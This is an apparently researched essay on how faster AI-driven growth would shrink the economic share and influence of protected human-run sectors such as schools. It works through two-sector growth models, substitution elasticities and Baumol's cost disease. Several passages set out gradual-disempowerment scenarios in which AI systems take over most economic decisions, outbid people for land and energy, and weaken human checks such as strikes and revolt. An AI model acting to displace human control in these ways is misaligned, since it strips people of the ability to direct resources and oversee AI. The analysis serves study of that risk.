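# How faster AI-driven growth changes the relative weight of protected human-run sectors

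## What it means for a protected sector to be overtaken

In a protected human-run sector, people do the work and make the operating decisions, and law, subsidy or custom keeps the sector at a certain size. If AI systems come to run the rest of the economy and make it grow much faster, such a sector could keep all the protection it was promised and still become a small part of the whole. Economics and history are as relevant as AI research to whether it would also lose influence, since faster-growing industries have overtaken farmers and landowners before.

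Scotland's local councils receive £186.5 million from the national government to bring teacher numbers back to their 2023 level, according to the Scottish Government's *Easing teaching workload*. Suppose a government went further and permanently guaranteed its public schools the same staff and the same budget after inflation, whatever happened elsewhere. If the schools began at 5% of the economy and everything else then grew tenfold, they would make up about half of one percent of output at the original prices, even though no teacher had lost a job and no school had closed.

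The AI-run sector is the part of the economy in which AI systems do most of the work and make most of the operating decisions, whoever owns it. The growth differential is the AI-run sector's growth rate minus the human-run sector's. If the schools don't grow, a differential of 2 percentage points a year takes about 116 years to produce the tenfold gap, and a differential of 20 points takes less than 13. The schools are protected in absolute terms, meaning they are guaranteed a given size (in output, jobs or real budget) but not a given share of the economy.

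The words "whoever owns it" matter because people may own the AI-run sector and could stay rich and powerful while teachers and nurses fall behind. A decline of the human-run sector is therefore narrower than a decline of humanity, though the two could well happen together.

### Why protection usually fixes a size

Most businesses cannot stay human-run for long if AI can do the work better. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence slowly and without any AI revolt, argues that companies which insist on close human oversight will fall behind rivals that hand decisions over to AI, possibly until they can no longer compete. The market selects for profit, so the slower firm loses customers, then investors, and eventually closes.

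A school that charges no fees is largely protected from that process. Taxes pay for it, the law can reserve the teaching for qualified people, and the state can step in when costs run over. For example, official forecasts imply that England's provision for children with special educational needs will cost £6 billion more than its funding in 2028–29, according to the eighth annual survey of education spending by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute. A company facing such a gap would shrink or fail. The Institute says the government could slow the growth in spending, top up the schools budget, or take the money from mainstream schools.

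Governments that shelter a sector in this way tend to promise it a certain size rather than a share of the economy. Ministers can count teachers and work out what they cost. Promising a share would commit the treasury to sums that nobody can forecast, and would oblige it to hire more teachers when growth in an unrelated industry, such as chipmaking, enlarged the economy. The government's current plans keep core school funding in England roughly constant in real terms from 2025–26 to 2028–29, so any economic growth in those years lowers school funding's share of the economy.

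The effect is easy to see over a longer period. Public spending on education in the UK fell from about 5.6% of national income in 2010–11 to about 4.1% in 2024–25. Real spending fell by 10%, mostly because graduates took over more of the cost of universities. But on the Institute's figures, education's share would have fallen to about 4.6% even if real spending had stayed constant. Ordinary growth, without any AI-run sector, therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the fall.

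A sector's "size" can also mean either its budget or its staff. The Institute projects that costs in England's mainstream schools will grow 0.5 to 1 percentage point a year faster than funding per pupil if that funding rises only with general inflation. A budget guaranteed in real terms therefore buys slightly fewer teachers each year, so guaranteeing staff numbers requires a rising real budget. Some guarantees are not met. The Scottish Government's *Materials and communications related to funding made available to local authorities* records that several councils failed to maintain their teacher numbers and that a census in December 2024 found a further drop.

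Proposition 98, a 1988 amendment to California's constitution, sets minimum funding for schools and community colleges using three formulas. Two of them start from the previous year's funding and adjust it for attendance and for growth in personal income or state revenue. The third, which currently applies, guarantees schools and colleges about 40% of the state's General Fund revenue. The state's estimate of the guarantee for 2025–26 rose from $114.6 billion to $125.3 billion within a year, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Tracking Changes in the Proposition 98 Guarantee* (2026). The state's strong tax collections were mostly due to investors' enthusiasm for AI and a rising stock market, according to the same office's *Proposition 98 Guarantee and K-12 Spending Plan* (2026). California's schools have therefore shared in the gains from the AI boom without doing anything to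 produce them.

They would also share in a bust. The office calculated that if state revenue fell $20 billion below the governor's estimate, the guarantee would shrink by about $8 billion. By November 2026 it was warning that a market collapse could open an annual state deficit of $35 billion by 2028–29 (Yu 2026, *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*). The legislature can also suspend the guarantee by a two-thirds vote of each house. The 40% is a share of state revenue, which keeps pace with an AI-run sector only if the state manages to tax that sector.

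One remedy that Kulveit and colleagues propose is close to a protected sector. They suggest taxing AI revenue progressively and using part of the proceeds to subsidise human participation in key sectors, but they don't expect this to achieve much in the long run. Measures that limit AI's role give up potential output, and the more they give up, the stronger the incentive to get around them. A country that adopts them alone may also see less scrupulous countries grow richer. Kulveit and colleagues see such measures mostly as stopgaps, useful while people look for a more durable solution.

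### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The same paper distinguishes two outcomes that discussions of AI and jobs often conflate. In the first, relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth but lose their share of economic influence. The share of national income that pays for human work falls toward zero, and people live instead on capital, government transfers or a basic income. AI systems control more of the economy's resources and make more of its decisions. In the extreme case, almost all activity might serve AI operations, such as building vast computing infrastructure, with no connection to anything people want.

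In absolute disempowerment, which is harsher, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich overall. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains that human life depends on, because human customers had become too small a part of their business.

Protection in absolute terms guards against absolute disempowerment. Teachers with secure jobs and a budget that rises with prices will not go hungry, provided that the price index tracks the things they need. If land and energy became expensive while nearly everything else became cheap, a budget tied to the average price could fall far short. The guarantee does not prevent relative disempowerment, because the sector's share of the economy can keep falling even when the government fully meets its commitments.

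Kulveit and colleagues think people might not notice relative disempowerment, because it would probably arrive along with fast growth and visible prosperity, "potentially masking the underlying shift in economic power". The figures that governments publish and voters follow, such as GDP and household income, would look excellent, but they don't measure who decides what the economy produces. They therefore want new statistics, including AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Their closest real-world parallel comes from culture. Many Indigenous peoples in North America now produce more elaborate traditional art and have stronger ties between tribes than before, but their cultures remain marginal within modern states.

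*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises a similar worry, starting from the cost of checking what AI agents do. Each firm gains by deploying agents faster than anyone can verify their work. Without shared means of verification and properly priced liability, the market drifts toward what the paper calls a Hollow Economy, where measured activity is explosive but humans control little of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Under this definition, formal authority could outlast both. A statutory guarantee is a form of formal authority, so a protected sector could keep its guarantee after people had lost their influence.

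This reasoning is untested, because no economy has gone through such a transition, and it depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, the gap in growth rates would narrow and the overtaking might stop partway. How bad relative disempowerment would be also depends on one's values. Someone who cares only about living standards will find it fairly easy to accept, but Kulveit and colleagues count it as an enormous loss even if life stays comfortable, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends it chose.

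### Two kinds of influence

Teachers in Scotland recently won a 90-minute cut in their weekly teaching time. It starts in August 2027 for primary and special schools, and two years later for secondary schools. The government agreed to pay the whole cost, including £40 million in 2026–27 to recruit the extra teachers, and the deal averted industrial action, according to Education Business' *Cut to classroom-hours for Scotland's teachers*. The deal shows that teachers have influence over their own sector's income, rules and survival. Influence over the wider economy would mean the ability to affect what other industries make or how Scotland is governed, and the deal does not affect either.

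A sector could keep the power to set its own terms long after it had lost any say over the rest of the economy. Its power over its own terms is also easier to study. Strikes, pay settlements and subsidy bills leave records, so historians and economists can check whether shrinking sectors still get what they ask for. Claims about influence over a whole economy rest far more on theory and a few historical analogies.

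Economic size gives a sector influence in several ways, and a falling share of the economy weakens some more than others. Purchasing power is the most direct, and it depends almost entirely on share. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and producers largely make what households will buy. A school system with a fixed real budget can still buy its desks, but suppliers with much larger customers will design their products and plan their factories for those customers.

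Tax revenue gives citizens influence because the state needs it. Governments that depend on taxing their citizens' earnings have a reason to keep those citizens educated and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if taxes on AI profits funded the government instead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with most of the paper but doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He recalls Mitt Romney's remarks about the 47% of Americans who pay no federal income tax. Those Americans still vote. A sector that depends on subsidies has little influence through taxes to begin with, because it costs the government more than it brings in.

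A group's success in lobbying depends on how much money it has relative to its opponents. Companies and wealthy people pay for campaigns and make donations, and politicians may favour an economically powerful industry even without being lobbied, because their constituents' prosperity depends on it. A teachers' union defending its own budget probably needs far less money than one trying to shape national policy on AI.

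A group with a small share of the economy can still stop a great deal by withholding its work if nobody else can do it. Mowshowitz regards this ability as one of the main things that keep institutions attentive to ordinary people, and he expects it to disappear as AI systems learn to do the work. A law that reserves teaching for humans would preserve some of teachers' leverage over parents and ministers, because AI could not replace them. But an AI-run sector that had no use for graduates could ignore a school strike indefinitely.

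The last route is force. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and a population can revolt, which limits what even a dictatorship can do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to weaken both limits, and Mowshowitz thinks the threat of rebellion gets too little weight in the paper's core claims. This route depends on the number of people and the quality of the machines facing them, and only indirectly on the sector's output.

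Votes do not lose weight as a sector's share of the economy shrinks, because a ballot counts the same however much the voter produces. Voting is therefore the obvious way for a shrinking sector to protect its position. But *Gradual Disempowerment* raises the concern that elections would continue while AI systems increasingly advised politicians, drafted laws and carried them out.

### How far AI has spread

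In the latest US Census Bureau survey, 25.0% of business establishments used AI, and 28.2% expected to be using it within six months, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share using AI had been between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. In computing and publishing, it is above 60%. Larger firms also use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged six successive rounds of the survey up to October and got 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, against 21% to 24% for those with fewer than 50.

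Other measures of AI use are much higher. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia early in the year and found that 69% of the firms were using AI. However, nine in ten of the executives reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

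None of these surveys counts businesses in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions, but firms' use of AI suggests that such businesses were still rare at the start of 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, found that 66% of firms using AI used it only to augment tasks that people performed. About 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 2% of firms reported that it had reduced employment. Use has grown and the models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are better treated as a lower bound than as a current estimate.

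Dividing the economy into a human-run and an AI-run sector is therefore a simplification. In practice, human and AI work mix within the same firm and often within the same task. This happens in protected sectors too: the Scottish plan to relieve teachers includes greater use of digital technology. A two-sector model can show how a difference in growth rates affects shares and prices once activities have been assigned to sectors. But it has to assume how to make that assignment, for example in a school that employs human teachers and uses software to plan lessons.

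## Compounding growth and substitution in a two-sector model

Suppose that every activity is either wholly human-run or wholly AI-run, so a school with human teachers counts as human-run whatever software it uses. The law fixes the human-run sector's output, while the AI-run sector's output grows. The difference between the two sectors' growth rates determines how fast the human-run sector's share of physical output falls. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between human-run and AI-run output when their relative price changes, determines whether its share of spending falls too. That share rises if buyers are reluctant enough to switch.

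### Compounding at fixed prices

Call the growth differential g. At the prices of the starting year, the ratio of human-run to AI-run output after t years equals its starting value multiplied by e^(−gt), where e is about 2.718. The ratio halves every 0.693/g years. That is about 35 years if g is 2% a year, 7 years if it is 10%, and 2.3 years if it is 30%. (These rates compound continuously, so the times come out slightly shorter than with yearly compounding.)

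How fast the human-run sector shrinks relative to the AI-run sector depends only on the difference between their growth rates. A human-run sector growing by 2% a year beside an AI-run sector growing by 12% shrinks in relative terms as fast as one that doesn't grow beside one growing by 10%. Guaranteeing modest growth therefore delays the decline, but the ratio of human-run to AI-run output still heads toward zero unless the human-run sector eventually grows as fast as the AI-run one.

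Nobody has measured g, but past productivity growth gives some sense of its scale. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate that total factor productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labour and capital, rose by 12.8% a year in the US computer industry from 1987 to 2017. Across US private business, it rose by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. A differential of 10% would require most of the economy to improve about as fast as the computer industry did from 1987 to 2017.

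The halving time is uncertain because growth forecasts for the whole economy vary widely. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Their fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then and thinks AI will automate work sooner than the two economists assume.

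In the example used for the rest of this section, the human-run sector starts with 20% of all spending, and g is 10% a year for 30 years. AI-run output then grows about twentyfold relative to human-run output, so the human-run sector's share at starting prices drops to 1.2%.

### Letting prices move

If AI-run output became twenty times as plentiful and human-run output did not, human-run output would be relatively scarce, and buyers who still wanted it would bid up its price.

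How far buyers bid up the price of human-run output depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which economists often assume is constant for simplicity. A 1% rise in the relative price of human-run output then reduces the quantity buyers want, relative to AI-run output, by ε percent. In this example the law fixes the quantity, so the price adjusts instead, and each 1% fall in the relative quantity raises the relative price by 1/ε percent. Since the relative quantity falls at the rate g, the relative price rises at the rate g/ε.

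Spending is price times quantity. If R is the ratio of spending on human-run output to spending on AI-run output, it grows at g/ε minus g, which gives:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−gt(ε−1)/ε)

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones derive the same relation for an economy where machines do some tasks and people do the rest. The human-run sector's share of spending is R/(1+R). In the example, R starts at 0.25 (20% divided by 80%).

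| Elasticity of substitution (ε) | Relative price of human-run output after 30 years | Share of spending (nominal share) | Share at starting prices (real share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | unchanged | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 4.5 times higher | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 20 times higher | 20% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | about 400 times higher | 83% | 1.2% |

When ε is above one, the two kinds of output are gross substitutes. The price of human-run output rises, but by less than its relative quantity falls, so its share of spending shrinks. With perfect substitutes, the price cannot rise at all, so the nominal share falls by as much as the real share. For example, a parent who sees no difference between a human-run lesson and an AI-run one will not pay extra for a human teacher.

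If the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors is exactly one, the rise in the human-run sector's relative price cancels the fall in its relative quantity, so it keeps 20% of spending however fast the AI-run sector grows.

When the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors' outputs is below one, the outputs are gross complements. Buyers find it hard to replace human-run output with the other sector's output, so its relative price rises faster than its relative quantity falls. The human-run sector's share of spending therefore rises to 83%, although it produces no more than it did at the start. Much the same mechanism causes Baumol's cost disease.

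Faster growth makes the sector's share of spending fall further when the elasticity is above one and rise further when it is below one. If g were 30% instead of 10%, the final share would be 0.3% at an elasticity of 2 and over 99.9% at 0.5. Small differences in the assumed elasticity also matter when it is close to one. At 10% growth, the sector ends up with 12% of spending at an elasticity of 1.25 and 30% at 0.85.

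A falling share also need not reach zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) argues that with an elasticity above one, capital's share of income can rise as capital accumulates, but it approaches 100% only if capital outgrows labour indefinitely or the two are perfect substitutes. He doubts that accumulation would continue forever, partly because rapid progress makes last year's AI obsolete and investors must earn enough to cover the loss. Likewise, if the growth differential between the two sectors closed after ten years, at an elasticity of 2 the human-run sector's share of spending would stop falling at about 13% instead of continuing down to 5.3%.

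The formula also assumes that somebody pays the higher price. A school that charges no fees cannot collect what parents would pay for a human teacher, so if its budget only keeps up with inflation, a low elasticity does not help it. The 83% in the table describes a sector, such as private tutoring, whose customers are free to bid up the price.

The boundary between the sectors may also move. Aghion and his co-authors describe two opposing effects. Automated goods become cheaper and their share of spending falls, but machines also take over more tasks, which raises the automated share. A law can stop the second effect inside a protected sector, but not outside it. The 20% in the example should therefore include only work that the law reserves for people. If it included ordinary offices and shops that later switched to AI, the human-run sector's share would fall even at a low elasticity.

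### If workers can move between sectors

Without a guarantee, the human-run sector would change size. Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth* (published in the *American Economic Review* in 2007), work out what happens when workers and capital move freely to wherever they earn most. All the sectors produce in the same way, except that productivity grows faster in some than in others.

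Because workers can move between sectors, they earn the same in each, and relative prices reflect relative productivity. If productivity grows faster in the AI-run sector by g per year, human-run output becomes more expensive relative to AI-run output at the rate g, whatever the elasticity ε. Buyers cut their relative purchases of human-run output at the rate εg, so the spending ratio R grows at (1−ε)g, as does the ratio of workers in the two sectors. Because workers move, the gap in output growth is εg, not g.

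In the example, an elasticity of 2 would reduce the human-run sector from 20% of spending to 1.2%. Its workforce would shrink to about a sixteenth, and its real share would fall to 0.06%. At an elasticity of 1, no workers would change sectors. At 0.5, workers would move into the human-run sector until it had 53% of both workers and spending.

Comparing the two formulas shows that fixing the sector's size divides the speed at which R changes by ε. The speed halves when the elasticity is 2 and doubles when it is 0.5. What this means in practice depends on whether the law sets a minimum size, a maximum or both:

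- **Elasticity above one.** A guaranteed minimum keeps workers whom the market would have drawn away, so the sector ends with 5.3% of spending instead of 1.2%. With perfect substitutes the market would close the sector as soon as AI-run output became cheaper. The guarantee keeps it open, but its share still falls at almost the full rate g.
- **Elasticity of one.** The guarantee makes no difference, because the sector would have kept its size anyway.
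- **Elasticity below one.** A guaranteed minimum again makes no difference, because workers want to join. Only a rule that keeps them out, such as a cap on licences, takes the sector's share to 83% instead of 53%. People already in the sector would gain from such a cap, since the relative price of their work would rise about 400 times instead of 20.

A guaranteed minimum therefore changes the outcome only when the elasticity is above one, and even then the sector's share of spending falls.

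The model of free movement fits an AI-run economy imperfectly because it needs workers who can leave the faster-growing sector, and an AI-run sector might employ few people to begin with. Once they had all moved to the human-run sector, the number of people would keep its output from growing much further, whatever price buyers offered and even if the law set no limit.

### Estimates from past spending

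Economists have estimated elasticities for broad groups of goods and services, but not for human-run and AI-run versions of the same thing. Most of these estimates are below one.

Ngai and Pissarides compared 13 US industries that mainly serve consumers, using five-year averages from 1977 to 2001. Industries whose prices rose faster tended to gain a larger share of total working hours. The slope of this relationship averaged 0.67. In their model the slope equals one minus the elasticity, which implies an elasticity of about 0.33. They call this estimate only indicative, because employment and prices influence each other. If that elasticity applied to the example, the human-run sector would end with about 65% of spending if workers could move, and 99% if the sector's size were fixed.

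Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2013), in *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation*, used US data from 1947 to 2010 to estimate how the spending shares of agriculture, manufacturing and services responded to prices and to total spending. The results depended heavily on how they classified spending. One version classified each purchase by what the household bought, so a cotton shirt counted entirely as a manufactured good. The other divided each purchase among the sectors that helped produce it, so the cotton counted as agriculture, the sewing as manufacturing and the shop's work as services.

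When each purchase is counted whole, the estimated substitution parameter is 0.85 (standard error 0.06), and rising incomes explain most of the change in spending. With relative prices held at their 1947 level and only total spending allowed to grow, the model still reproduces the great majority of the shift toward services. When purchases are instead split by type of work, the parameter is 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and prices matter much more.

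The share formula assumes that people who become richer spend the extra money in the same proportions as before. If they spend more of it on nurses and live music, the human-run sector's share can hold up even at an elasticity above one. Near-zero substitution between broad categories is also compatible with a great deal of substitution within them. Herrendorf et al. give the example of going to the cinema instead of a sports match. Both use buildings and the work of entertainers, so switching between them barely changes the division between goods and services. An AI tutor and a human tutor would also both count as services, so we can infer little from these estimates about the choice between them.

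Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, come closer to that choice by dividing services in two. Productivity grows faster than the services-sector average in "progressive" services and slower in "stagnant" ones. They find that goods and services as a whole are complements, as in the earlier studies, but that the two kinds of service are substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution above one.

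They infer this partly from the timing. Until about 1970, stagnant services became more expensive relative to progressive ones, and relative spending on them rose. Their relative price then began to rise faster, but relative spending levelled off. If the two had been complements, relative spending should have risen faster too. They argue that stagnant services are luxuries, which people buy more of as they grow richer, and that after 1970 the switch to cheaper alternatives offset this effect. A survey with 87,017 observations of US households from 1999 to 2015 also supports their model. It shows the income effect, since better-off households spend a larger share of their budgets on stagnant services.

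In the model, stagnant services' share of spending falls to zero in the long run if their productivity grows more slowly than a threshold rate, however strongly people prefer these services as they get richer. Productivity growth close to zero is below that threshold. The model lets workers move, so a guaranteed minimum would slow the decline. The model is still the best evidence that services with slow and fast productivity growth can be substitutes even when services and goods are complements.

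### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017; final version 2021) examines both consumer spending and production. Nordhaus defines a singularity as an economy whose growth keeps accelerating because of information technology, and he dates its arrival to when growth passes 20% a year. A growth differential of 30% would probably require something similar, so his tests are relevant to both g and the elasticity.

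On the consumer side, he compared changes in spending with changes in price for 89 categories of US consumption from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, as expected with an elasticity below one. Information technology, a group that included internet services and telecommunications, was a partial exception, because its share rose in every period he examined while its prices fell steadily. But when he analysed the group's six categories separately, he found no consistent sign of an elasticity above one.

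Substitution in production matters more for a singularity. If firms can easily replace labour with information capital (computers, software and the like), cheap computing attracts ever more investment and growth speeds up. If they can't, better computers eventually stop making much difference to growth. In Nordhaus's simulation, the quantity of labour is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Capital ends up with nearly all income, but wages also rise extremely fast. Workers can therefore be disempowered in relative but not absolute terms, because they become far richer while their share of income collapses.

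He then applied six tests to US data that ended between 2012 and 2015. Three were negative:

- Productivity growth was not accelerating. It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1% a year from 2000 to 2014.
- The ratio of capital to output, which should surge before a singularity, had been falling slowly since 1960.
- Industries outside information technology showed no broad burst of productivity, which they should have done if the statistics were missing large improvements in the technology they bought.

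A fourth test was ambiguous, because he could not reliably distinguish the elasticity between capital and labour from one. The remaining two were weakly positive. Capital's share of income had been rising by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000, but it would not reach 80%, the level at which growth passes 20% in his simulation, until around 2100. Information capital made up a growing part of all capital, but its trend implied a wait of more than a century.

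Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. This was reasonable given his data, but it is weak evidence about the 2030s because all of that data predates large language models. He also estimated his dates by extending slow trends in a straight line, which would miss a sudden change in how easily machines replace people.

More recent work on production still puts the elasticity between capital and labour below one. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that favours 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They also note that the share of income US businesses pay for the use of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power became vastly more abundant, but its price fell so far that its owners received a smaller share. If AI-run output followed the same path, human-run output would gain a larger share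 of spending. However, these figures describe how firms combine machines and workers, not how consumers choose between AI-run and human-run services, such as a parent choosing a tutor.

### Why AI-made substitutes may be different

Past estimates of the elasticity of substitution mostly compare things that serve different needs, such as food and services, which are therefore poor substitutes. But developers build AI tutors to do the same job as human tutors. The elasticity rises as AI tutors become more like human ones, and estimates made before AI tutors existed could not have captured this.

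The gap in growth would also be far larger than any in the data. To fit US history from 1869 to 1998, Ngai and Pissarides assume that productivity in services grew 1 percentage point a year more slowly than in manufacturing. The relative price of services would then have risen by a factor of about 3.6 over those 129 years. With a differential of 10% a year, the same gap in productivity would open in 13 years. People who tolerated a slow price rise over several generations might look for alternatives if it happened that quickly.

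The elasticity may itself respond to prices. Coey (2025) argues that when productivity rises sharply in one sector and stagnates in another, inventing substitutes for the slow sector's output brings a large reward. His example is a live string quartet, which recordings have partly replaced over the past 150 years. The reward is greatest when human-run output has become very expensive, which happens when the elasticity has been low.

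In the worked example, a sector of fixed size with an elasticity of 0.5 would reach 53% of spending after 15 years, and its relative price would have risen twentyfold. If a good AI-made version then appeared and buyers began to behave as if the elasticity had been 2 from the start, the sector's share would drop immediately to about 11%, and its relative price would fall to roughly twice its starting level. After 15 more years, the share would be 5.3%. An income that depends on scarcity is therefore much less secure than the sector's smooth rise over the first 15 years would suggest.

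It is hard to know in advance whether this will happen. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* argues that today's average elasticity is not enough to establish whether a bottleneck exists. The paper responds to a model in which AI boosts the tasks people can do remotely, and remote work easily replaces other work. Buyers can switch first wherever switching is easy, so an average measured at that stage could look high even though the remaining human work is very hard to replace. An average can also look low because good substitutes have not yet reached most buyers.

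Alder, Boppart and Mueller note in *A Theory of Structural Change That Can Fit the Data* that researchers disagree about whether unchanging preferences can explain past shifts in spending between sectors. If preferences did change, an elasticity estimated over one period might not hold in the next, even without AI.

A low elasticity could still persist for some kinds of work. Coey accepts that no machine can perfectly substitute for something people want specifically because a human made it. The law can have a similar effect by requiring a qualified person to teach a class or sign a prescription, since even a very capable AI system could not legally replace that person. But such a rule covers only the activity it names. If a law required a human teacher for every school lesson, families could obey it and still leave most of the teaching to an AI tutor at home.

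## Baumol's cost disease: why slow-growing services take more of spending

Baumol (1967) explained in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* why some services get steadily more expensive even without mismanagement. A teacher or musician produces about as much in an hour as ever, but employers must keep their pay in line with pay in industries where output per hour keeps rising. Economists call this the cost disease. A service affected by it can keep or even increase its share of spending while its share of physical output falls.

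### Baumol's two sectors

Baumol divided the economy according to the role of labour. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours went into making it, so the manufacturer can cut those hours without spoiling the product. In teaching and live music, people pay for the work itself. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and audiences would object to any attempt to reduce that.

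His model has two sectors and ignores all costs except labour. In the stagnant sector, an hour of work always produces the same amount. In the progressive sector, output per hour grows at a rate r. Workers can move between the two, so both pay the same wage, which Baumol assumes also rises at the rate r. If W is the starting wage, and a and b are the amounts that an hour of work produces at the start in the stagnant and progressive sectors, then after t years:

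Cost per unit in the stagnant sector = W × e^(rt) / a

Cost per unit in the progressive sector = W / b

Higher output per hour cancels out the higher wage in the progressive sector, but nothing offsets it in the stagnant sector, so the stagnant sector's relative cost rises at the rate r without limit. If wages stayed flat, the progressive sector's costs would fall at the rate r, and the stagnant sector's relative cost would rise just as fast.

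Suppose the wage is $30 an hour and an air conditioner takes five hours to make. The air conditioner costs $150 and the quintet's performance costs $75. If wages and manufacturing productivity both grow by 2% a year, the wage reaches $60 after 35 years. The air conditioner now takes two and a half hours to make and still costs $150, while the cost of the performance has doubled to $150. At 10% a year, the same change would take about seven years. A school could offset the doubled wage by raising class sizes from 25 pupils to 50, but Baumol gives 50 as a size that causes deep concern in elementary schools.

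The stagnant sector's relative output depends on demand. If the two sectors' shares of spending stay constant, as they do at an elasticity of one, the stagnant sector's output shrinks toward zero relative to the progressive sector's. Baumol thought that some services would survive as luxuries, that amateurs would take over others, and that theatres might need donations. Large private houses had already almost disappeared because even wealthy people were unwilling to pay for the staff.

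If demand is insensitive to price, or a subsidy keeps the two sectors' outputs in proportion, workers have to move into the stagnant sector. Suppose that sector starts with 20% of workers, and productivity in the progressive sector grows at a rate r of 10% a year. After 30 years, the stagnant sector would need 83% of workers to keep the outputs in proportion, and growth in total output would have slowed from 8% a year to 1.7%.

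Protection in absolute terms is a smaller commitment, because it allows the other sector's output to grow faster. In Baumol's model, labour is the only cost and everyone earns the same wage, so each sector's share of spending equals its share of workers. If a government guaranteed the jobs of 20% of workers and kept their pay level with everyone else's, they would receive 20% of spending however fast the other sector's output grew.

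An AI-run sector that employed hardly anyone would not need to outbid schools for staff, though, so teachers' pay might not follow its productivity.

### Prices and quantities in health care and education

In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), Nordhaus tested Baumol's predictions on US industries from 1948 to 2001. Industries with slow technological progress clearly had rising relative prices, and their real output fell relative to other industries. Where such an industry gained a larger share of spending, rising prices must have more than made up for its shrinking share of real output.

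Higher prices explain only part of the recent growth in US health spending, although health care looks like an obvious case of Baumol's cost disease. Health spending rose 7.2% in 2024 while GDP rose 5.3%, bringing health spending to 18.0% of GDP, according to the California Health Care Foundation's *National Health Spending Almanac* (2026). Greater use of care and more complex services accounted for half of the increase and higher prices for roughly a third, according to The Fiscal Times' *Healthcare Spending Jumped to $5.3 Trillion, or 18% of Economy, in 2024* (2026).

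Health care prices rose by 2.5% that year, compared with general inflation of 2.9%, according to California Insider's *US Health Spending Explained in 5 Charts*. Care therefore became slightly cheaper relative to other prices, even as its share of GDP increased. Hospital prices came closer to Baumol's pattern, rising by 3.4%, the most since 2007, according to CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. But hospital spending grew by 8.9%, mainly because the use and intensity of services were recovering from the pandemic, as KFF's *Hospital Spending Accounted for 40% of the Growth in National Health Spending* explains.

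Health care's share of GDP in 2024 was similar to its share over most of the previous decade, according to the American Medical Association. Official projections show the share rising from 18.4% in 2025 to 20.6% in 2034, and health prices rising faster than general inflation for the rest of this decade, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*. A year or two of data so soon after a pandemic is a poor test of a trend that Nordhaus measured over half a century. Still, the recent rise came mostly from people using more care.

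If the law fixes a sector's size, the sector can keep its share of spending as the economy grows only if someone pays a higher relative price for its output.

The British government has not fully covered the rising cost of education. Education's share of national income has fallen since 2010, although the Institute for Fiscal Studies expects costs in England's mainstream schools to rise faster than general inflation. Baumol expected American families to keep paying higher university fees because good jobs increasingly required a degree. But a finance ministry can decide to spend less, and the cost disease then shows up as larger classes or lower relative pay.

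### Computers' share of GDP

Computers are a good test of whether a progressive sector can shrink as a share of spending because its output becomes cheap. Their share of US business income has fallen since about 2000. Jones (2026) reports in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s.

Firms have not bought enough extra computing to offset its falling price, because computing is only useful in combination with other things. In Jones's example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

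If AI follows the same pattern, its share of spending may not start to fall for a long time. Computers' share of income rose during the late-1990s boom before it fell, so a rising AI share during an investment boom would not show that AI is an exception.

Computers are also only part of AI. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) treat AI as a combination of software, data and computing power, and note that software-related assets are earning a rising share of income. Much of the investment comes from a few leading AI companies, so the national figures may reflect those companies' activity more than their customers'. Cloud services also make these figures harder to interpret, because a firm that rents computing records a running cost rather than an asset. Even so, Bontadini and colleagues' estimates of how firms respond to prices are consistent with the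 explanation Jones favours for computers.

### Weak links

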